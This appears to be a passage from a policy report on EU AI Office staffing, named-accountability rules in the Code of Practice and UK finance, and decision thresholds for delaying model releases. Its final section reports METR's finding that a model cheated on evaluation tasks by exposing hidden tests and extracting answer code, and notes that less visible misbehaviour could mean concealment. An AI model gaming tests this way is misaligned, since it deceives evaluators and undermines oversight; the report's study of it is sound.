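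The AI Office's slow hiring also shows the limits of the reply, since the law created the posts but did not change the Commission's staff rules. A legislature can allow for slow hiring by introducing duties before penalties. The EU left a year between the two, which gave the office time to recruit people who could understand what the companies sent.

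## How many people does oversight need?

The AI Office had a year to recruit before it could impose penalties, but nobody had settled how many people it needed. Published estimates run from about 100 to more than 200, but some cover only the staff who supervise general-purpose models, while others cover everyone who implements the AI Act. The number matters for the first view because, if 40 people can do the work, unfilled posts in Brussels are weak evidence of a worldwide shortage. A team of 160 would equal about one in seven of the people estimated to work on AI safety in 2025.

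### Where the estimates come from

The highest and oldest figure comes from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two units that enforce the Act (regulation and compliance, and AI safety) by the end of 2025. He noted that Henna Virkkunen had promised 200 staff for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and he wanted the same ambition for AI. He also pointed out that UK AISI had more than 150 staff and no law to implement.

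Neither comparison measures how much work the office has. UK AISI does research that a regulator could leave to others. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the platform team could draw on years of experience in enforcing competition law. A less experienced team might need more people for the same number of cases. Voss's one reason specific to AI was that the office needs expertise in every systemic risk, in the market and in the law at the same time, but he did not estimate how many people each subject requires.

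The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 100 full-time staff for the safety unit and 200 for the whole AI Act team. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports these numbers without explaining how they were reached. The drafters knew the procedures well because they had written them, so their guess deserves some weight.

The figure of 160 comes from the open letter of July 2026, in which eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to reach that number by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, whose director was another signatory. The number probably originated with the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising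 general-purpose models by the same year. Lawfare and AI Founders both give the figure without explaining how anyone arrived at it. (It has nothing to do with the 160 staff that the whole AI Office was due to reach in 2025, a total that Transformer already thought might be too small.)

Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report, puts the need at more than 150 people and also gives no method. It seems to have taken the estimate from an AI researcher it calls Théophile Touzet, whom it credits with the figure of 35 current enforcement staff. A few days earlier, Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, had given the same figure to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. If the Swedish report meant her and got her first name wrong, its estimate is not independent of the letter, because SaferAI was one of the organisations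 behind the letter.

The Commission's own plans are smaller. It has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget, which would bring the two enforcement units from 72 people to about 110. (That proposal is a likelier source for the Associated Press's "additional 38 people" than the existing safety unit, which also happened to have 38.)

Germany's government is one of the few to have set out its reasoning on staffing. A draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body that would enforce the AI Act there, and the full document contains detailed staffing projections. The German body would supervise many kinds of AI systems instead of a few advanced models, so its total does not apply to Brussels, although the same method could be used there.

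### A workload calculation

A simple version of that method multiplies the number of reviews by the time each one takes. All the figures here are invented, except that 15 is the top of the range of providers that the Code's drafters expected. Suppose each provider makes three major releases a year, a review takes 12 person-weeks, and an official works 40 weeks a year:

providers × releases × person-weeks per review ÷ working weeks = 15 × 3 × 12 ÷ 40 = 13.5 people

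Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumptions | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| 15 providers, 3 releases each, 12 person-weeks per review | 13.5 |
| 5 providers instead of 15 | 4.5 |
| 6 releases a year instead of 3 | 27 |
| 24 person-weeks per review instead of 12 | 27 |
| 24 person-weeks per review, plus two five-person investigations | 37 |
| 24 person-weeks, 6 releases and two investigations | 64 |

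The figure of 37 is close to the safety unit's current size only by coincidence, so it is not evidence that the unit is large enough.

Doubling the review time would add 13.5 people, more than the two investigations need together. Doubling the number of providers or releases would add just as many, but outsiders can count providers and releases. Nobody appears to have published how long a review takes, and the plausible range is wide. An official who reads the company's Model Report and asks a few questions might need four weeks, so all 45 reviews would need 4.5 people. If officials repeated the most important tests, each review might take 40 person-weeks, and the office would need 45 people.

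So the result depends mostly on how far officials rely on a company's own tests. The Commission argues that companies must prove their services are safe, which in effect supports short reviews. That approach works only if officials can tell a sound proof from a weak one.

The calculation can also help check the larger estimates. If 160 people ran two investigations and spent the rest of their time on 45 reviews, each review would take 150 × 40 ÷ 45 ≈ 133 person-weeks, or more than three people working on a single release for a year. A staff of 160 makes sense only if they have a lot of other work.

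The officials also have other work. Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties under the Act, even if its models pose no systemic risk, and officials must also handle incident reports, complaints and new guidelines. A recent amendment added to the office's remit AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises and interview people when supervising these systems, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The providers are not all American, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* names the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek among those the safety unit will supervise.

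Counting releases also misses what happens after them. Gardhouse and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents, whose risks depend on the tools and permissions users give them. The Act relies largely on reports companies file before a model goes on sale, so officials may learn little about a danger that appears months later. Monitoring 15 providers at half a post each would add 7.5 people. Investigations may also take more than five people. When an agent causes harm, the model, an outside tool and the customer's settings may all have contributed, and a different company may hold the records for each.

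Staffing for the annual average can also leave the office short of people when releases cluster. With 13.5 people in teams of three, the office can run four reviews at a time, each lasting four weeks. If eight companies release models in the same month, perhaps to keep up with one another, half of the reviews must wait or every model gets half the attention. To handle such peaks, the office needs either enough staff that some are spare in quiet months or a way to borrow people in busy ones.

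### Depth in one subject or cover for all of them

Gardhouse and colleagues argue for a larger AI Office by comparing it with METR, a private organisation that evaluates advanced models. METR employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. The AI Office's safety unit has 38 people to cover chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that if METR needs 30 people for part of one problem, the AI Office will struggle to oversee all of them.

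This is a good argument about breadth, but it does not show how many people the office needs. METR develops and runs new tests, while an official can often use the results. A private organisation's size also reflects what its funders will pay for. Still, expertise in one subject rarely substitutes for expertise in another. If the office wanted three specialists in each of the four areas, so that a resignation or long illness did not leave a gap, it would need 12 people even if no company released anything. The workload calculation treats all staff as interchangeable, so it leaves out this minimum.

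A small office can narrow its work instead, but people disagree about what to drop. Chloé Touzet wants officials to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and suggested cyber risks as one possible starting point, but said they should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because nothing dramatic has happened yet. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told Dagens PS that the Commission should resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. She thought officials should not choose which risks to focus on based on headlines. Officials could follow both proposals by examining a few companies for every kind of risk, but they would then need the full range of specialists.

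More testers would also need more computing power. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office will obtain it for large evaluations, and renting it commercially could expose sensitive data. Until the office has something like UK AISI's priority access to national supercomputers, another ten testers might spend much of their time reading reports instead of running tests.

### What the first information requests show

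The best evidence that a small team can be effective is that the office made its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. The Mondaq briefing dates the first requests to 29 August 2026, while Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026) and an earlier legal account date the requests to leading AI companies to 24 August.

One set covered the security of models, outside evaluations and how companies monitor a model once it is on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. They had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law.

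Writing these requests took legal skill, because each one must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. But to identify the recipients of the second set, officials only had to check whether a summary existed and whether the company had been in touch. They could then send much the same letter to all of them.

The replies take much more work, especially on safety. The Code lets a company choose the measures it considers appropriate if it justifies them. An official who disagrees must show that the justification fails, often without a numerical target to measure the company against. That may mean finding a flaw in a test that the company designed and the official has never run. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this flexibility makes enforcement harder.

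Imposing a fine is even harder, because the company can challenge it in the EU's courts. With as much as 3% of its worldwide turnover at stake, the company can afford to hire more lawyers and technical experts than the whole safety unit employs. The Commission would need a full record of what officials asked for, how they tested the model, what the company replied and why officials rejected its explanation.

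Some invented figures show how unequal these tasks are:

- Checking 30 training-data summaries at one week each takes 30 person-weeks, less than one official's year.
- Analysing ten detailed replies on safety at 12 weeks each takes three officials a year.
- Defending one contested decision with five people for three years takes 15 person-years.

The office could therefore send dozens of letters with its present staff and still be unable to fight two large cases at once. Companies that suspected this would have less reason to settle.

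By late November the Commission had gone further and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but it was still gathering information. If the answers are inadequate, the office's next step would be to evaluate a model itself. Finding something the company had missed would be far better evidence of the office's capacity than asking more questions.

How often the office takes these steps will also affect how many people it needs. AI Founders predicts that a team of about 36 would act selectively, mostly in response to complaints, and that systematic enforcement would become possible with about 80 people, half the proposed 160, but it gives no basis for that threshold. Touzet thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Lawfare reports that providers are watching whether information requests become routine or remain exceptional. Routine requests would produce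 a steady flow of replies, each of which would need a reader who understands it.

### Work that outsiders and software could do

The AI Office can use outsiders instead of permanent staff for much of its technical work. But the law gives the Commission the powers to investigate and penalise, and some decisions have to stay with its officials.

| Source of help | Task it could take over | Decision for a public official |
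|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Spotting new risks and advising on test methods | Whether a warning justifies an investigation |
| Contracted evaluators | Running tests of a model | What to test, and whether the result shows a breach |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Watching tests and checking records as staff create them | Whether the company has met its legal duties |
| Annual auditors | Checking whether a company followed its own procedures | Whether a failure requires correction or a penalty |
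| AI tools | Searching documents and test logs, comparing reports | Which findings are reliable enough to act on |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a risk at EU level. The Commission has also filled the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser by appointing Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

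How much sixty experts add to a unit of 38 depends on how much time they give. If each contributed ten working days a year, the total would be 120 weeks, or three full-time officials. The panel is more useful for its range of expertise than for the working time it adds. A unit with no specialist in virology, for example, may need one only a few times a year, and can ask a panel member.

Contracted evaluators could do more of the routine testing and help in months when several companies release models together. The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. But Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess advanced models as even thinner than the office's own staff. Many potential contractors may also want work from the companies they would be testing. The office would still need people able to question a contractor's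 result, as in the hypothetical case at the start, where the score looked like a pass until someone read the logs and found the crashed runs.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could address a weakness in the Code's reporting rules, which let a company's own staff decide which test runs are important enough to report to the regulator. An evaluator who was present for the tests could notice omissions that officials in Brussels wouldn't know to ask about. But the pledge is voluntary, and a company could restrict access after an unwelcome finding. The AI Office could rely on these evaluators only if they had the right to report to it directly and enough independence to use that right.

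Audits required by law are harder for a company to withdraw from. The Illinois law SB 315 requires one a year. Yearly audits are frequent enough to check whether a company keeps proper records and follows its safety framework, but too infrequent to replace reviews of individual models. If a company has three major releases a year, at least two would reach the market without a new audit. An Illinois audit would also check compliance with Illinois law, so officials in Brussels could use it as evidence but would still have to decide whether the company had complied with the AI Act.

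These outsiders would also create work for the office. If it received an audit from each of 15 providers and spent two person-weeks on each, reviewing them would take 30 person-weeks. Alerts from the panel and reports from embedded evaluators would add to that. Outside help reduces the need for testers more than the need for experienced officials, who have to weigh conflicting reports and decide what to do.

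AI tools might save time on both kinds of work, for example by finding every crashed run in thousands of pages of logs or every change between two versions of a safety framework. If they cut reviews from 24 person-weeks to 12, the office would need 13.5 fewer people in the calculation above. The saving would be smaller if officials had to check most of the output, and they would have to check anything they meant to use in a penalty case. The best tools may also come from the companies under investigation. An official who used one company's model to examine that company's test results, or a competitor's, would have to explain to a court why the analysis was trustworthy.

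## Does naming an accountable person change decisions?

Even if many officials review a company's evidence, they mostly see a decision that someone inside the company has already made. Rules on AI governance increasingly try to specify who makes that decision. In the hypothetical case at the start, where two executives each left a warning to the other, such a rule would have made clear who was responsible but might not have changed the outcome. An executive whose name is on a release may study the test results more closely, or may just keep better records.

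AI companies have not had named safety roles for long enough to show how often naming an accountable person changes decisions. British banks have had named accountable senior managers since 2016, so most of the useful evidence comes from finance.

### Four responsibilities in the Code of Practice

The eighth commitment in the European Commission's Code deals with who does what. In the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, and the Code describes one way to do it:

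| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including through risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product |
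| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Under the Code, a company with this arrangement is presumed to have met the requirement, but a company may choose a different arrangement. Smaller companies can give the oversight role to a single board member. A provider may also show that it complies with the AI Act without following the Code, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

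Making the head of product the owner of the risk gives responsibility to someone who can change the model or move the launch date. If a safety officer owned the risk instead, the people who control the launch could treat safety as someone else's job. The head of product usually wants to launch, however, and the Code deals with this conflict of interest by requiring a second executive to monitor the first.

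The commitment does not settle what happens when the two disagree. It does not give the monitoring executive stop authority, so a company could comply and still let the head of product have the last word. The company would at least have to describe the arrangement in its safety framework, which goes to the AI Office. It must also keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the office on request, so officials could find out afterwards who had decided.

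Under the same commitment, the company's management must oversee the supply of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with one of these responsibilities. A risk officer who has to ask the research team for computing power to repeat a test depends on the people they are supposed to check. The Code requires only that the resources be appropriate to the risk, and sets no minimum.

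### Human overseers in the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who can borrow money. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

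The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that its safety laws already cover.

Article 26 covers both the overseer's skill and their power, which few rules on AI staffing do. But that power extends only to the system they oversee. A bank employee could reject a lending tool's recommendation or switch the tool off, but could not make the developer withdraw the model behind it. Overseers also need time to use their authority. An employee who has to review 300 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. The bank could then say that a trained person oversaw the decisions, and that person could be blamed for a bad one they had no real chance to catch.

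### Who decided at three AI companies in 2025

The companies' safety frameworks cover the larger decision of whether to release a model at all. The table shows how three companies divided responsibility for that decision in 2025. It may now be out of date, because the frameworks change often and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| Policy | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is told |
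|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Staff who report on the model's capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate procedure; the board keeps its usual powers over management | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the company goes ahead |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | The chief executive or someone they designate | The board | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
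| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Not specified | Governments, where appropriate, if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not reduced |

(The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside Anthropic's management that elects some of its directors.)

Anthropic's officer had the strongest formal position of the three. If neither the officer nor the chief executive could approve a release alone, the officer had something close to a veto. OpenAI's advisory group could only make recommendations. If the chief executive ignored them, the board could reverse the decision, but this safeguard works only if directors learn of the disagreement before the launch and are willing to overrule the chief executive. Google DeepMind gave the decision to a body, which makes it harder for an outsider to tell which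 person would answer for a mistake.

Companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor and committee resemble the Code's assurance and oversight roles. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that appointed a weak auditor or a board committee that rarely met would face only criticism.

### Titles that outrun the capacity behind them

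A company can create a safety title in a day. Most evidence on what else the holder gets comes from corporate compliance, the larger of the two job markets described at the start.

*Who Governs Data in the AI Era* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) examined 1,143 privacy vacancies that American employers advertised in the summer of 2025. Of these, 51% mentioned AI, but only 68 had "AI" in the job title. Some employers had added AI duties to an existing post, as with a "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". The AI duties were spread across legal, compliance and data-management jobs.

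The study suggests that many employers were adding AI duties to privacy work. It cannot show whether AI governance is also becoming an occupation of its own, because the researchers searched for privacy jobs and so left out any AI governance post advertised separately. They also had no other professional vacancies for comparison, and by 2025 many kinds of job advertisement may have mentioned AI. Readers cannot tell from an advertisement whether the person hired also got more time, more staff or a say in which AI systems the company used.

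Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied one such post in *Engaged AI Governance*. Jarvers held it himself, as AI governance officer at a start-up that made training software for industry and had about ten people in development and related roles. The company's AI management system was certified, but he had been doing the governance work alone, explaining the law to colleagues and asking for their attention while they prepared product launches.

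In November 2025 he ran a workshop, for which managers allowed 90 minutes, where eight colleagues sorted 14 requirements from the AI Act by effort and benefit. The developers were keen to log what the AI did because they also wanted to use the logs to trace customers' complaints. They found that their earlier design choices already met the Article 14 requirement on human oversight and that they mainly had to document those choices. They put technical documentation and formal risk management in the "Money Pit" category, for work with high effort and low benefit.

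The workshop won the officer some allies and led to a 12-month plan. But seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and money, and final responsibility for compliance stayed with him. The study covers one small company, was conducted by the person whose job was at issue, and involves products that were not high-risk under the Act. It still shows that a company can have a named officer and a certificate while relying on one employee's spare hours for nearly all its governance work.

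### How British finance names its managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". This led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave.

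The regime has three main parts:

- Senior managers, such as chief executives, finance chiefs and the chairs of risk committees, need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to control their area.
- Firms must certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are "fit and proper".
- Basic rules of conduct apply to almost everyone.

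Firms also have to draw up a map of who is responsible for what, and to ask previous employers for references covering six years, so a record of misconduct can follow someone to the next job. When a senior manager is unexpectedly absent, someone can cover without approval, but under rules in force since April 2026 the firm has only 12 weeks to apply for it. (CAISSI has had an acting director for longer than that.)

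The Code of Practice is much less strict than the rules in finance. No regulator approves the executives described in the Code, and the Commission fines the company rather than the executives. If naming people made no difference in finance, where regulators can punish them personally, it would be unlikely to achieve much in AI.

### What firms told their regulator

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) is the main official assessment. In 2019 and 2020 the regulator surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms and some of their senior managers, questioned its own supervisors, held interviews and reviewed its data. Among those who responded, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had brought meaningful improvements in behaviour.

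The survey results need caution because banks were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules, as the PRA acknowledged. The question was also about behaviour across the industry, so a manager could answer yes without having changed any decisions. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions the PRA regulates. This is a smaller problem, because about 120 answers from a balanced sample can give a fair picture.

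The best independent figure comes from the Banking Standards Board, an industry body that surveys bank staff. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. These employees were judging their bosses rather than themselves, and had less reason to please the regulator. But the group of staff surveyed grew over those three years, and banking changed in other ways, so the regime may explain only part of the rise.

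The regime's staggered start allowed a better test. Banks joined in 2016, but most asset managers and financial advisers joined only at the end of 2019, so a researcher could have compared the two groups in between. The PRA could not make that comparison because it looked only at firms that both regulators supervise.

Its more persuasive evidence is about how supervisors work. After meetings with a firm, they increasingly wrote to ask which senior manager would deal with each risk they had found. About 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Some firms reported that it had led to better handovers between senior staff and a clearer idea of what the board was responsible for. These changes are modest, but they are the sort that would have helped the manager whose warning neither of two executives took responsibility for. The AI Office could easily copy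 the practice by asking companies to name an executive for every problem they promise to fix.

### Few people have paid a penalty

Fear of punishment can be the main reason for better behaviour only if punishment is reasonably likely. Between the start of 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals. The FCA opened 34, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to figures obtained under freedom-of-information law and reported in MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The two totals may overlap because both regulators supervise the largest firms.

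The PRA explained that cases take years and that most of the ones it had concluded were about breaches of older standards. That explanation was reasonable in 2020 but is less convincing now. According to a law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, regulators had still brought no case by 2026 under the duty of responsibility, which lets them act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

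Firms rarely reported their own managers either. They must tell the regulator when they give someone a formal warning, suspend or dismiss them, or cut their pay for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held roughly 7,850 posts between them. That is about one report for every 2,200 years of service in a post:

7,850 × 4.5 ÷ 16 ≈ 2,200

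Senior managers may behave very well, or firms may prefer to let people leave quietly. The PRA called the number modest and said it was hard to know what the right number would be.

The evidence on pay is similar. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting bonuses after nearly 400 serious events, but the bonus rules were older than the regime, and the PRA could not show that naming senior managers had added anything.

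Approval before appointment may have had more effect than punishment afterwards. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications for senior posts. It had never formally rejected anyone, but firms withdrew 98 applications that year, about 7%. Some of these withdrawals probably happened because the firm or candidate expected a refusal, and others for ordinary reasons such as a better offer.

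If the regime worked as well as firms said, it seems to have done so mainly by making responsibilities clear and giving supervisors someone to call. That is encouraging for the Code of Practice, which relies on clear roles but has no personal penalties. But the possibility of a penalty may have made managers take those calls seriously, even if regulators almost never imposed one.

### Britain keeps the names and cuts the paperwork

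The government is now trying to halve the regime's burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) reported that respondents to an earlier review broadly agreed that individual accountability had been good for the industry. They complained mostly about administration. Firms had to renew certificates every year for about 139,000 people, including some junior traders who many respondents thought posed no serious risk.

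The first changes took effect in April 2026. The FCA (2026) expected them to cut certified roles by about 15%. In October the regulators proposed to abolish certification and to replace advance approval with notification for some senior posts. The PRA expects about 43% fewer applications for approval as a result, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). The regulators estimate that firms would save around £2 billion over ten years. They aim to publish final rules by the end of June 2027.

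Chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs would still need the PRA's approval. Heads of internal audit and chairs of risk committees would be among those who no longer need it, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). These two roles are a bank's closest equivalents to the assurance and oversight roles in the Code. Firms would still have to check that candidates were suitable, but the regulator would no longer check them first. The regulators accept that reducing the burden may increase risk.

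A government that wants less regulation has kept the core of the regime, which suggests that firms and officials both find named senior managers useful. Firms also have a reason to praise this cheaper part of the system, because they want to remove the expensive part.

An AI version could be much smaller. If 15 companies each named six senior people, a regulator would have 90 to approve at first and only a few new ones each year, whereas the PRA alone approved 1,130 applications in 2024–25. Assessing the 90 would still take officials who could tell whether a candidate understood the risks, and the AI Office has few to spare.

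### Scapegoats and defensive files

Naming one person can make everyone else less careful. If a company calls someone its safety officer, engineers may stop raising doubts because safety now seems to be that person's job. After an accident, the company can dismiss the officer and keep the launch schedule that caused it. These risks are greatest when the officer can advise but not decide, as at the start-up, where one employee had final responsibility but others controlled the time and money.

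British finance reduces this danger by holding the most senior people accountable. The chief executive is always a senior manager, and people are judged on whether they took reasonable steps, not on whether something went wrong. Most firms in the PRA's survey thought that individual responsibility worked well alongside the board's collective responsibility, although a few reported some tension. The Code similarly makes the head of research or product the owner of the risk.

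The reasonable-steps test creates a different problem, because a manager can prepare for it by collecting documents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident. If it does, there is a 50% chance that a regulator will hold the executive responsible, at a personal cost of £2 million. The expected cost to the executive is:

0.02 × 0.5 × £2,000,000 = £20,000

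The executive can spend the next month on more testing, which would halve the risk of an incident, or on paperwork, which would cut the chance of being held responsible to 10%:

| Choice | Chance of an incident | Chance of being held responsible | Expected personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 50% | £20,000 |
| More testing | 1% | 50% | £10,000 |
| More paperwork | 2% | 10% | £4,000 |

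Paperwork is the better choice for the executive, although it does nothing for anyone else. If launching on time brings a £200,000 bonus, none of these amounts is large enough to justify a delay. Bigger penalties would make testing more attractive, but they would increase the appeal of paperwork by more. Doubling the penalty would raise the executive's saving from testing by £10,000 and their saving from paperwork by £16,000.

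A regulator can change the calculation by looking at what the file contains. A record made before the release, with the test results, the objections and the reasons for overruling them, takes some thought to produce and is hard to fake later, whereas an executive can sign a form confirming that they have read the safety framework without any thought. Some people in finance told the PRA that more detailed guidance on what senior managers should do might discourage them from using their own judgement, since managers can stop thinking once they have completed a checklist.

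Personal responsibility can also affect who takes the job. Some British firms found it hard to recruit senior people from information technology and digital services, partly because their skills were in demand but perhaps also because people in those sectors were unfamiliar with the regime. Others worried that firms would avoid risk by replacing each manager with someone similar, but the PRA had too little data to confirm or reject this. AI companies would recruit from the same technology businesses, and a cautious candidate might refuse a post in which they would be blamed for a launch they could not stop.

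The records that companies must keep under the Code could eventually show whether naming an accountable executive changes decisions. Officials could count how often the monitoring executive advised against a release or asked for more tests, and check what the owner did next. If the owner still went ahead on the planned date nearly every time, naming an executive would have made very little difference.

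## Can judgement under uncertainty be defined and tested?

Test results can remain unclear even when a named person owns the release decision. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three different figures from the same test runs: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

### One set of runs, three results

METR gives a model software tasks and estimates the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The more than 100 tasks take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task the model exposed the hidden tests by hiding code in its interim submissions, and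 on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimate depends on how an evaluator treats those attempts. The first three columns below come from METR (2026), and the last is an interpretation.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Question it comes closest to answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long a task can the model finish within the rules? |
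| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does it do when it doesn't cheat? |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts | How long a task can it get through by any means? |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions.

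Ten more evaluators would have produced the same three numbers. They could have improved the next measurement by building tasks that are harder to cheat on or by trying different instructions, since METR thinks the wording affects how often a model cheats. A manager would still have to choose which number to use this week, and the right one depends on the decision. A customer who wants reliable software should probably look at the lowest figure, while a security team should worry more about the highest, since an attacker doesn't care whether a model follows the rules.

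METR also had to interpret the misbehaviour itself. It found the overt cheating partly reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A checklist that scored every drop in bad behaviour as an improvement would not account for that possibility.

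### A rule for when to act

Decision theory offers a simple way to say how much evidence is enough. Suppose a company can delay a release. If the model is harmless, the delay costs C for nothing. If the model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, the harm costs L. Call the probability of harm p. The expected cost of a needless delay is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of going ahead is p × L. Delay is the cheaper choice when:

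p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

With a delay that costs $50 million and harm that costs $5 billion, the threshold is:

50 ÷ (50 + 5,000) ≈ 1%

A delay rarely prevents all of the harm. If it averts only a tenth, it saves $500 million instead of $5 billion, and the threshold rises to 50 ÷ (50 + 500) ≈ 9%. (The formula charges nothing for a delay that proves justified. Charging $50 million for every delay gives 1% and 10%, which makes little difference.)

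Many organisations instead ask for proof that harm is likely. A manager who waits until harm is more likely than not is using a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if a needless delay would cost as much as the harm. At a probability of 20%, this manager would go ahead, even though going ahead has an expected cost of $1 billion, compared with $40 million for delay if delay would prevent all the harm. A high standard of proof is appropriate when a regulator wants to fine a company for something it has done, but a precaution can be justified by weaker evidence.

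The rule leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. If a $5 million test could reliably show whether the model is dangerous, the company should run it before accepting a $50 million delay. A test as ambiguous as METR's would be worth much less. Before release, more testing is itself a precaution, because the model stays on the company's own computers in the meantime. Once the model is on sale, or is already working inside the company with internet access, the danger continues while staff gather evidence.

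People also dispute the costs. If a rival could use the delay to take the lead, executives may put C at $500 million, which raises the threshold from 1% to 9% without any new evidence about the model. The company also pays for the delay, while other people suffer most of the harm. With C at $50 million, if the company expects lawsuits and lost business to cost it only $100 million of the $5 billion, its own threshold is 50 ÷ (50 + 100) ≈ 33%. Its managers could therefore be excellent judges of risk and still release models that the public would want them to hold back.

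### Fixed triggers and discretion

A company can decide in advance how it will respond to a given result, or leave the decision to senior staff. Most safety frameworks do some of both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the response in advance for a model that reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

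OpenAI has much more freedom in deciding whether a model has reached that level. Automated tests have scores, set beforehand, that indicate the model may have reached it. Senior staff then use what the framework calls "holistic judgment", which includes considering how reliable the tests were. They can decide that the model has reached the level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation.

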